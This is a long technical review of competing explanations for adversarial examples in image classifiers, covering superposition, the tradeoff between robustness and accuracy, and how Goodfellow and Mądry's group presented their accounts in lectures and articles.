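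Suppose a layer with two units represents fur by the direction (1, 0) and wheels by (0.6, 0.8), and the rest of the network reads the amount of fur from the first unit. A picture with wheels of strength 0.5 and no fur produces the activations (0.3, 0.4), so the network gets a false fur reading of 0.3. It can learn to correct for this by subtracting 0.3 from the reading and setting negative results to zero. But if an attacker raises the wheel signal to 1, the reading becomes 0.6, and the network still detects 0.3 of fur after the subtraction, though the picture has none. The network could have avoided this interference by placing the two directions at right angles, but with a third feature, at least two directions would have to overlap.

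An attacker would normally use many small overlaps at once. If a hundred features each overlap with fur by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the fur reading. Ordinary images almost never activate so many of them together, so the network can work well on those images without any protection against this. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations look like noise because they mix traces of many features that share only their overlap with the target. The false readings can then be combined in the same way to produce further false readings in the next layer.

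### Changing superposition and robustness in toy models

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its input is a list of 100 numbers, each of which is a feature. The model compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. If all 100 features have directions of length 1, there are five features per hidden unit, and any number above one indicates superposition. The attacker tries to make the reconstruction as bad as possible by changing the input by up to 10% of its average length.

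In the first experiment, Gorton and Lewis varied superposition and measured vulnerability by training 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, apart from a dip where the model arranges its features in pairs that point in opposite directions. With a different attack, designed to damage one chosen feature as much as possible, the correlation was about 0.99. Changing how often features appear also changes the data, but they argue that this should make the models with more superposition look more robust, not less.

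They then reversed the experiment by training the models on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs, and the number of features per unit fell. Ordinary models had about twice as much overlap between features as robust ones. The robust models were also more robust than their lower superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the amount.

If we ignore b and the ReLU, a change of length ε to the input can alter a reconstructed feature by at most ε times the square root of the sum of its squared overlaps with all the feature directions, counting its overlap with itself as 1. For 100 directions spread evenly in 20 dimensions, that sum is 100/20, or 5, so an attacker can alter a feature by up to √5, or about 2.2, times as much as in a model without superposition. Adversarial training reduces superposition in this model because the overlaps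 make the attack stronger, so training against the attack penalises them almost by definition. The mechanism applies less directly to image classifiers, because they choose a label instead of reconstructing their input, and an attacker can alter their features only by changing the pixels.

### Evidence from ResNet18

Nobody can list the features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different L2 budgets, and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

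Gorton and Lewis could not think of another change to the network that would produce this result. Another possible explanation is that robust networks ignore fine detail, so their activations may vary mostly along a few directions. Such activations would be easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlap.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active for clean and adversarial images. In the last of ResNet18's four stages, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 for FGSM examples and 351 for PGD examples. In the third stage, the averages were 73, 75 and 101. An attack that works by activating many features slightly would cause a large rise like the one under PGD. The rise could also occur because the autoencoders, which were trained on ordinary images, need more features to describe any unusual activations. Gorton and Lewis attribute the small effect of FGSM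 to its being a weaker attack.

They could not change the amount of superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed. They admit that no method for this exists, so the ResNet18 experiments only change robustness and measure the effect on superposition. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one, but the evidence that it may be the main one comes mostly from the toy models.

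### Superposition and the feature account

Superposition could supply the mechanism that the feature account lacks. Ilyas and colleagues showed that perturbations contain patterns that predict the target class, but did not explain why tiny amounts of these patterns have such a large effect or why they look like noise. Gorton and Lewis use superposition to explain why training on mislabelled adversarial images works. In their view, a perturbation combines traces of many features that are useful in themselves, and a new network can learn from them.

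If interference were the only cause of adversarial examples, though, the new network should fail. In the example with fur and wheels, an attacker makes the original network classify a picture as a dog by adding traces of wheels. A new network trained on many such pictures, all labelled "dog", would learn that wheels mean "dog". It would then do badly on natural images, where wheels mean "truck". This kind of adversarial example is a bug in the sense of the Distill discussion.

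The two accounts are easier to reconcile because an attacker can add a little of a real feature, such as fur, as well as exploit interference. In the toy model with 100 evenly spread features, the strongest perturbation against one feature uses that feature directly along with every feature that overlaps with it. The feature itself accounts for a fifth of the effect, and interference accounts for the rest. A second network could learn from the feature itself even though interference causes most of the effect. If real networks behave the same way, D_det shows that perturbations contain useful features, but not that those features cause most of the errors.

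If each network's features overlapped differently, the interference part of the perturbation would fool only the network under attack. But at 8/255, 99.8% of successful PGD examples against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network changed the copies' outputs by at least a tenth of the gap between natural images of the two classes. Either the useful part of the perturbation is strong enough to do this alone, or networks trained on the same data develop similar overlaps. In the second case, the copies would respond alike to patterns that have no predictive value on natural images, and the ensemble measure would count those patterns as features of the data.

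## What each explanation implies for the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually classify fewer unmodified images correctly than ordinary networks do. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD lost about eight percentage points of standard accuracy. If adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label, a robust network has to ignore useful information, and some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. If they exploit flaws unrelated to the data, it should be possible to remove those flaws without losing accuracy.

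### How large the loss is

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured the loss of accuracy at several attack sizes in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In the table, each adversarially trained network is tested against L-infinity attacks of the size it was trained on. The last column shows how an ordinary network performs under the same attack.

| Data | Training budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of an ordinary network |
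|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.31% | – | – |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.36% | 95.05% | 29.45% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.37% | 89.92% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 92.20% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The loss in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew from 2.6 percentage points at the smallest perturbation budget to 12.6 at the largest. Mixing unmodified images into the training batches reduced this loss but also reduced robustness. At a budget of 8/255, standard accuracy rose to 84.72% and robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

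On MNIST, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 raised standard accuracy by 0.05 points. That is only five digits in a test set of 10,000, but Goodfellow and colleagues had also reported in 2014 that adversarial training lowered an MNIST network's error on unmodified digits. Many researchers therefore thought of it as a strong form of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images. Tsipras and colleagues found that this view holds when training images are scarce. Adversarial training then raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered standard accuracy.

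These figures show how particular training methods perform. A tradeoff is unavoidable only if no possible classifier is both accurate and robust, and proving that requires a task whose data distribution is known exactly.

### A task with an unavoidable tradeoff

Tsipras and colleagues constructed such a task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

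Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d, which is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Their average is far more reliable, because the noise mostly cancels:

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=2}^{d+1}x_i\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\left(\eta y,\;\frac1d\right)$$

The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean three times as large, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely mainly on the weak ones.

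An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y and gives it exactly the distribution it has in the other class. The average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, not only the one that averages. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

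$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% standard accuracy, the limit is 76%.

The reason is that the attack produces inputs that no classifier can tell apart from unmodified ones. Call an input mixed if its strong feature points to one class and its weak features come from the other. Of the unmodified inputs, 5% are mixed, and their weak features come from the correct class. Under attack, 95% of inputs are mixed, and their strong feature points to the correct class. A classifier has to treat both kinds of mixed input alike. To keep its error on unmodified inputs at 1%, it can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of the mixed ones. Under attack it is then right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%.

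A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, and adversarially training a linear model produces such a classifier. This robustness lowers standard accuracy by almost five points, and no amount of extra data reduces that loss.

The result depends on the attacker's budget and on p. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01, the averaging classifier is still right 97.7% of the time and beats the strong feature on both standard and robust accuracy. If the strong feature were right 99% of the time, the theorem would allow a classifier with 99% standard accuracy and 99% robust accuracy. The tradeoff arises only when the robust features predict the label less well than all the features together.

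Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. They ranked the pixels by how strongly each correlates with the label. A classifier given ordinary training on only the top-ranked pixels was more robust than an adversarially trained one. As they added lower-ranked pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. This matches the model, but a linear classifier can only compute a weighted sum of the pixels, whereas a deep network could combine them into more reliable features.

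The exchange can also be gradual. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers the same kind of Gaussian task as Ilyas and colleagues, with class means μ and −μ and covariance matrix Σ. The weights Σ⁻¹μ give the highest standard accuracy. The most robust classifier of any kind instead uses

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \tau\,\big\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\big\|_2=\text{budget}$$

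where the budget is in the L2 norm. In the earlier example of two equally informative coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the most accurate weights are 1 and 10. For a budget of about 0.13, τ is 0.1 and the best robust classifier gives both coordinates equal weight.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 92.1% | 69.2% |
| Most robust | 86.3% | 82.0% |

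Only the first rule reaches 92.1%, so the tradeoff persists even for someone who knows the distributions exactly.

### The distance between image classes

The classes overlap in both tasks, but classes made up of photographs of different objects may not. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest image of another class.

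| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the perturbation budget. The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet were measured after removing a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

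They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart and the budget is at most r. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest member. Moving an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays the same. They conclude that the tradeoff in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

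The theorem is correct, but it concerns every image that could occur, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the datasets are representative. The argument depends mostly on that assumption, because the L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value, and among thousands of values at least one usually differs a lot.

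Suppose someone draws 50,000 inputs from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features each. Every pair of inputs from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over 60 times the budget of 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier for this task can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust.

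Yang and colleagues' reply to the Tsipras model compares the perturbation budget with two different quantities. They say that the model's theorem needs a budget at least twice the mean of the weak features, while real budgets are far smaller than the separation they measured between classes. In the example, the class means differ by 0.06 in each weak feature, while the closest inputs of opposite classes differ by more than 4.

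The measurements rule out one simple reason for a tradeoff, that the datasets contain many near-identical images with different labels. Such pairs would force every classifier to make errors under attack. Some function classifies every image in these datasets correctly, even under attack, but a function that has effectively memorised the images may not work on new ones.

### Data, computation and choice of model

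*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. Which reason applies depends on how accurate the robust classifier has to be. In the task with one strong feature, a classifier with 95% robust accuracy exists, but one with 99% does not.

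Bubeck and colleagues challenge the idea that no robust classifier exists by pointing to people, who seem to recognise objects robustly and with few errors. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision is therefore evidence that a robust classifier can match human accuracy, but not that it can reach the highest accuracy possible for a machine.

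Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that adversarial examples can result from a shortage of data. In their main model, each class is a normal distribution around its own mean, with the same variance in all d directions. They choose the variance so that a single training example is enough for good standard accuracy. Robustness in the L-infinity norm requires a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to √d.

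For example, let d be 10,000, let each coordinate of the class mean be 1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier that uses one labelled example as its weights is more than 99.9% accurate, because its errors in different coordinates mostly cancel. But those errors also make its weights about four times as large on average as those of the true mean, and an attacker can exploit every error. An attack that changes each coordinate by up to 0.25 cuts the classifier's accuracy to about a half. If the classifier averages 25 examples, the errors in its weights shrink by a factor of five, and the same attack does almost no damage.

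In this model, enough data gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. This is the main difference from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the most accurate classifier remains vulnerable even with unlimited data.

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that data are the main obstacle. They prove that if a robust classifier exists among a finite set of candidates, the number of examples needed to find one grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Schmidt's task has about 2^d candidates, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. However, the method requires testing every candidate on the training data, which is infeasible in practice with 2^d candidates.

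Their main result concerns this gap between data and computation. They hide two well-separated distributions in a few randomly chosen directions of data that otherwise looks like Gaussian noise. A simple linear classifier can separate the classes, but it isn't robust. A robust classifier also exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But an algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many queries in d to find it. Most common training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, work from such averages.

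This proves that computation can be the obstacle. It is less clear whether computation is an obstacle for photographs, because the hidden directions are designed to be almost impossible to notice, while the outlines and textures that people use to recognise objects are not. Adversarial training finds some of those outlines and textures.

The last possibility, a poor choice of algorithm, includes a poor choice of model. Nakkiran argued in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than an accurate one. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, summarise his result for one particular task. Every linear classifier for it satisfies

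$$\text{robust error}+(\text{standard error})^{\gamma}\;\ge\;1$$

for some γ above zero. If γ were 0.5, for example, a linear classifier with a standard error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%. On this view, the tradeoff comes from restricting the classifier to a simple form.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as another result about linear classifiers. A more complex model would help with Nakkiran's task but not with the task in that theorem.

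Their own theorem covers the other extreme, where the classifier can take any form. They compare the boundary that is best under attack with the boundary that has the highest standard accuracy. The distance between the two is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The ideal boundary therefore moves only slightly when ε is small.

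This does not contradict the unavoidable tradeoff above, because the theorem assumes that the data have continuous densities, whereas the strong feature takes only two values. The constant also typically grows with the number of dimensions, in proportion to d in the smooth case. With a budget of 6/√d, as in the example with the weak features, the limit would then grow with √d and be of very little use. The guarantee for finite data is weaker still, because it requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits. Training may need far fewer examples, but the theorem can't be used to prove that.

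### What the explanations predict

None of the main explanations was designed to answer whether robustness must cost accuracy, and most of them answer only with an additional premise.

| Explanation | Implication for the tradeoff | Reason | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Permits one | A sum of many weak inputs can be accurate but is easy to shift | Whether the classifier has to be nearly linear |
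| Concentration, theorems about errors | Accuracy and robustness rise together | The fewer errors there are, the farther away the nearest one can be | Whether errors already lie as far away as the theorem allows |
| Concentration, theorems about changes of label | Entails one | Any classifier that uses several labels has a change of label close to most inputs | Whether the classes are spread widely enough |
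| Boundary position | Predicts little or no loss | Straightening the boundary away from the data changes few labels | Whether the directions in which images hardly vary are uninformative |
| Non-robust features | Entails one, given the premise | A robust classifier has to give up predictive patterns | Whether robust features alone predict the label less well |
| Bugs | Predicts no necessary loss, and possibly a gain | A flaw that reflects no pattern in the data is of no use on new images | Whether a method can remove the flaws without other side effects |
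| Superposition | Depends on the size of the network | Reducing interference means more units or fewer features | Whether the network has room for all the features it needs |

The linearity hypothesis most closely matches the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Averaging 10,000 of these features is a linear rule, and an attacker can defeat it by shifting every input slightly, as in the 2014 argument. The hypothesis does not settle whether some nonlinear rule would be just as accurate and harder to shift, though Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that one would. They described a tension between robustness and ease of training, which need not affect the accuracy of the trained model.

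Two results based on concentration of measure have opposite implications for the tradeoff. On the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, a network becomes robust by making fewer errors, and a perfect classifier would have no adversarial examples. The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, however, applies even to a classifier that is always right. A classifier can avoid it by giving every input the same label, which makes the classifier useless. This would be a true tradeoff if the theorem applied to photographs at the usual perturbation budgets, but measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that it does not.

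For accounts based on the position of the boundary, the tradeoff depends on whether the low-variance directions carry information about the label. Melamed and colleagues study directions in which the data do not vary at all. Removing the leftover random weights there cannot change the label the network gives any natural image, so robustness requires no loss of accuracy. The geometry is almost the same in the Gaussian example above, where the second coordinate hardly varies, but that coordinate is as informative as the first, so turning the boundary away from it lowers accuracy by 5.8 points.

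The feature account, which people most often associate with an unavoidable tradeoff, establishes only that networks use fragile patterns that predict the label. If several robust patterns carry the same information, a network can drop the fragile ones and stay just as accurate. The tradeoff is unavoidable only if the robust patterns are not sufficient. The D_det experiment, in which a network learned from perturbations alone, shows that fragile patterns are informative by themselves, but it does not test whether they add anything to the robust ones.

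Removing bugs should not reduce accuracy, at least in principle. If they come from overfitting, as in Nakkiran's black and white squares, removing them could even improve accuracy on new images. But a method aimed at bugs may also suppress useful patterns. Adversarial training penalises anything an attacker can exploit, whether it is a bug or a useful pattern.

If superposition explains adversarial examples, the accuracy lost in making a network robust depends on the network's size. To remove all interference, the toy model of Gorton and Lewis, with up to 100 features in 20 hidden units, would have to keep only 20 features or grow to 100 units. Its size was fixed, so adversarial training left it with fewer features. A larger network could keep more features with less overlap, so the explanation predicts that the loss shrinks with size if the network uses the extra room to reduce overlap.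 It might instead use that room to pack in more features.

### Evidence from more data

Yang and colleagues found that robust training fails mostly on new images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of the training images correctly, and 93.5% of them under attack. On test images the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was large enough to be accurate and robust on the images it had seen. This fits a shortage of data better than a shortage of capacity, although memorising images robustly is easier than learning features that are robust on all images.

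If too little data is the problem, extra images should improve accuracy on both unmodified and adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) illustrates this with a curve-fitting task in which the ordinary solution is simple and the robust one is a staircase. The ordinary fit needs only a few points, but the robust fit needs points along the whole line. With few points, the robust fit has a larger error on unmodified inputs, and the difference shrinks as points are added. The ordinary fit can label the extra points, so a person doesn't have to.

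Robust self-training uses the same idea for images. An ordinary classifier labels a large collection of unlabelled images, and a second classifier trains on them adversarially. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this eliminates the tradeoff in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, with additional images from the Tiny Images collection, the method reduced both standard and robust error compared with adversarial training, whatever the number of labelled images. This is good evidence that part of the observed loss of accuracy comes from limited data. A version that Yang and colleagues ran without the additional images was more accurate than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but slightly less robust.

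These findings seem to conflict with those of Tsipras and colleagues, who saw adversarial training become harmful as the training set grew. They can both be right if adding data first helps the ordinary network more and later helps the robust network more. With very few images, an ordinary network performs poorly, and adversarial training helps by regularising it. With more images, the ordinary network improves faster and a gap opens. With many more, the robust network may catch up. It is not yet clear whether it would catch up completely, as in Schmidt's model, or level off below the ordinary network, as in the task with one strong feature, since a gap that is still shrinking is consistent with both.

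### Evidence from network size and training methods

Network size mattered in one comparison by Yang and colleagues. They trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST with TRADES, a form of adversarial training in which a parameter sets the weight given to robustness. At the highest weight, the smaller network's standard accuracy was 97.54%, compared with 99.20% after ordinary training. The larger network's standard accuracy did not drop (99.59%, compared with 99.51%), and its robust accuracy was 98.73% at a budget of 0.1. The smaller network reached only 97.50% on its training images, which suggests that it lacked the capacity to be both accurate and robust. This supports both Nakkiran's argument about complexity and the prediction from superposition, but two networks on one easy dataset are weak evidence for either. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) concludes more broadly, from theoretical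 work, that robust training requires a lot of data and many parameters.

Yang and colleagues also added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting. Robust accuracy in the table was measured against a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031, so stronger attacks might lower it.

| Dataset | Training | Standard accuracy, without and with dropout | Robust accuracy, without and with dropout |
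|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ordinary | 95.85%, 96.66% | 2.66%, 1.52% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.68%, 93.05% | 54.17%, 57.90% |
| SVHN | TRADES, medium weight | 91.85%, 94.10% | 54.37%, 62.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.81%, 93.87% | 0.00%, 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.51%, 85.20% | 43.51%, 43.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, high weight | 84.46%, 84.69% | 48.58%, 52.32% |

On SVHN, dropout improved the robust networks' accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs, and the gap to ordinary training shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points for TRADES. Since both accuracies could improve at once, the earlier networks were not at an unavoidable limit, though one may still exist at higher accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network in the table is still more than eight points less accurate than the ordinary one.

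Later work has tried to find out which part of adversarial training causes the unnecessary loss of accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, singled out training images so close to the decision boundary that a change of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, could make the network misclassify them. Weakening the perturbations of these images during training hardly affected the robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and it improved standard accuracy when the strength was suitably chosen. Weakening the perturbations of the other images made the network less robust. If this holds more widely, some of the perturbations used in standard adversarial training lower accuracy without improving robustness.

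The explanation is less settled than the effect. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that networks learn the hardest adversarial examples too thoroughly. They found that successful attacks on an adversarially trained network changed its class scores less than failed attacks did. But an image near the decision boundary needs only a small change in its scores to be misclassified, so successful attacks would tend to include many small changes even if this explanation were wrong. Both papers propose training methods and report higher standard and robust accuracy than a dozen or more earlier methods.

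The choice of which weights to train also affects accuracy and robustness. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, adapted image classifiers already trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. One method updated only the roughly 5% of weights with the largest gradients under attack. Another, LoRA, left the original weights unchanged and trained small additional matrices. On ViT-B, a widely used transformer for images, the first method beat LoRA by 3.04 points in standard accuracy and 2.83 points in accuracy under 20-step PGD. It was also more robust than adversarial training of the whole network against all four attacks tested. The data and the starting network were the same, so the difference comes from the training method.

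An adversarially fine-tuned ViT-B in the same study had 85.04% standard accuracy and 43.60% accuracy under 20-step PGD. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had reached 87.3% and 45.8% under the same type of attack and the same budget. A newer architecture and training on ImageNet were thus not enough to improve on the early result.

In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues noted that the best defence on CIFAR-10 still had a robust accuracy below 50%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the 2026 comparison by Salvatore and colleagues reaches 71.07% at 8/255, and the best ImageNet model in *VanillaBench* reaches 64% at 4/255. The early networks therefore did not stay below 50% because of a property of the images.

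Comparisons among networks trained only for accuracy, however, suggest a tradeoff. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On a curve they fitted, the perturbation needed to fool a network, measured in the L-infinity norm, shrinks to about a third of its size as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Such networks may become more accurate by using finer and more fragile patterns, as the feature account predicts. But the more accurate networks also had different architectures, and none was trained to prefer robust patterns, so the trend is weak evidence about the best combination of accuracy and robustness that a network could reach.

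## How the proponents of each explanation teach it

Ian Goodfellow taught the linearity hypothesis for several years after proposing it, and he stated it more firmly in his teaching than in his paper. Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT taught adversarial examples before and after it published the feature account in May 2019. The group was cautious at first, but some of its later summaries leave out limits that its members had accepted in the Distill discussion.

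### From "we hypothesize" to "fact"

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that neural networks "are too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation." Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for the data-science website KDnuggets, lists myths and follows each with a correction labelled "Fact". One of the myths is that the extreme nonlinearity of deep models causes adversarial examples. The correction begins tentatively, "Our latest experiments suggest that deep models behave too linearly," but the label presents it as established.

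His list of myths also includes the pocket explanation. He argues against it by citing a network that classified roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses with high confidence, which shows that the network is wrong over large parts of the input space. But this example does not refute the pocket explanation, which concerns errors very close to photographs, because random noise is far from any photograph.

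*Deep Learning* (2016), the textbook Goodfellow wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, discusses adversarial examples as part of regularisation. The 2014 paper had argued that a linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. The textbook goes further, saying that purely linear models "are not able to resist adversarial examples because they are forced to be linear". This claim is too strong, because Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for half-black and half-white images has 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples.

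The textbook's account of the remedy is better supported. It points out that neural networks can represent functions that are nearly constant around each training example, so they can learn to resist small changes. This fits the later finding that robust networks have a nearly flat loss around their inputs.

### The case against overfitting

Goodfellow (2016) presented two possible causes on consecutive slides in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley on 5 October 2016. The slides are titled "Adversarial Examples from Overfitting" and "Adversarial Examples from Excessive Linearity". Goodfellow (2017) used the same pair in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* at a workshop in September 2017.

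Two sets of notes on Goodfellow's 2017 lecture for CS231n, Stanford's course on image recognition, record why he preferred the second cause. Chadha (2020), in *What are adversarial examples?*, summarises his argument that if adversarial examples came from overfitting, separately trained models should make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Lecture 16*, a student's notes in Chinese, adds that the difference between an image and its adversarial version can be added to other images and will fool the model on those too. Goodfellow concluded that the cause was systematic and looked more like underfitting, meaning that the model is too simple for the task.

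A linear model predicts the second observation, because a perturbation η shifts its score by w·η whatever the image, but other explanations predict it too. If a perturbation contains a pattern typical of dogs, it should push many images towards "dog". In the setting Melamed and colleagues analysed, where random initial weights remain after training, one direction also works for every input, except that its sign flips between the two classes.

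The first observation rules out overfitting only for adversarial examples that transfer. Nakkiran later made examples that fool one network but almost never fool another, which is what Goodfellow argued overfitting would produce.

His Berkeley slides also list other vulnerable models, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. He uses these examples to show, correctly, that the problem is not peculiar to deep learning. But linearity cannot be the reason that decision trees are vulnerable, because a tree compares inputs with thresholds, so its output stays constant until an input crosses one and then jumps.

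A later slide in the same lecture attributes the problem to the training objective. According to the slide, a neural network can represent either a vulnerable function or a resistant one, but maximum likelihood, the usual objective, does not make it learn the resistant one. The resulting vulnerability could then take the form of excessive linearity, but a network with a very irregular loss surface would also satisfy the objective.

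In his keynote notes, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) does not return to linearity as a cause, but this is not a retraction, because the keynote was about defences. He had hoped that something simple, perhaps Bayesian deep networks, would solve the problem. Instead, training directly against the attack gave the best results, and the resulting robustness did not extend to other kinds of change.

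The keynote ends with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Goodfellow had also used the story in 2016 and 2017, as an example of getting the right answer for the wrong reason. The story fits the feature account better than the linearity hypothesis, because the questioner's movements did predict the answer as long as the questioner knew it, and anyone who controlled those movements could make the horse fail.

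### Demonstrations of linearity

The easiest demonstration to run in class is FGSM, an attack Goodfellow derived from the claim that models are too linear. *Lecture 16* gives its success rate on ordinary networks as 99% and takes this as support for the claim. But a successful step shows only that the model makes an error at the point the step reached, and the error could have another cause.

Suppose an attacker moves an image a fraction t of the way through the budget in the FGSM direction, and the correct class's lead over its nearest rival is

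$$s(t)=1-0.5\,t-2\,t^2$$

The slope at the original image predicts a lead of 0.5 at the full budget, so a linear model with that slope would still classify the image correctly. The actual lead is −1.5, so FGSM succeeds, but curvature accounts for 2 points of the 2.5-point drop. A better demonstration would plot the predicted lead beside the actual one, or check whether PGD does better than FGSM with the same budget.

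Goodfellow also shows plots of a network's class scores along a line. In the KDnuggets article, the line passes through a photograph of a car, with −10 to 10 times an adversarial perturbation added to it. The scores are nearly straight far from the photograph, and he uses this to explain why networks are so confident about meaningless images. The plot suits that purpose, but it is weaker evidence about small perturbations. A network made of rectified linear units has a finite number of straight pieces along any line, so its scores must become perfectly straight far enough out. Only the middle of the plot shows how straight they are within the perturbation budget.

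A third demonstration is a set of maps that Goodfellow made with David Warde-Farley and Nicolas Papernot. *Lecture 16* describes each square as a two-dimensional slice of the input space with a CIFAR-10 test image at its centre. Moving right follows the FGSM direction, and moving up or down follows a random direction at right angles to it. White marks inputs that the model classifies correctly, and other colours mark errors. The model misclassifies inputs on the right-hand side of the squares, and a nearly straight edge separates them from the inputs it classifies correctly.

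The maps are good evidence against small, scattered pockets, since the errors fill a wide, connected region. The student's notes also treat them as near proof that the model is too linear, but a nonlinear score can produce a straight edge too. If the lead in the example above does not depend on the vertical direction, the map has a straight edge at t = 0.59, even though the score is strongly curved.

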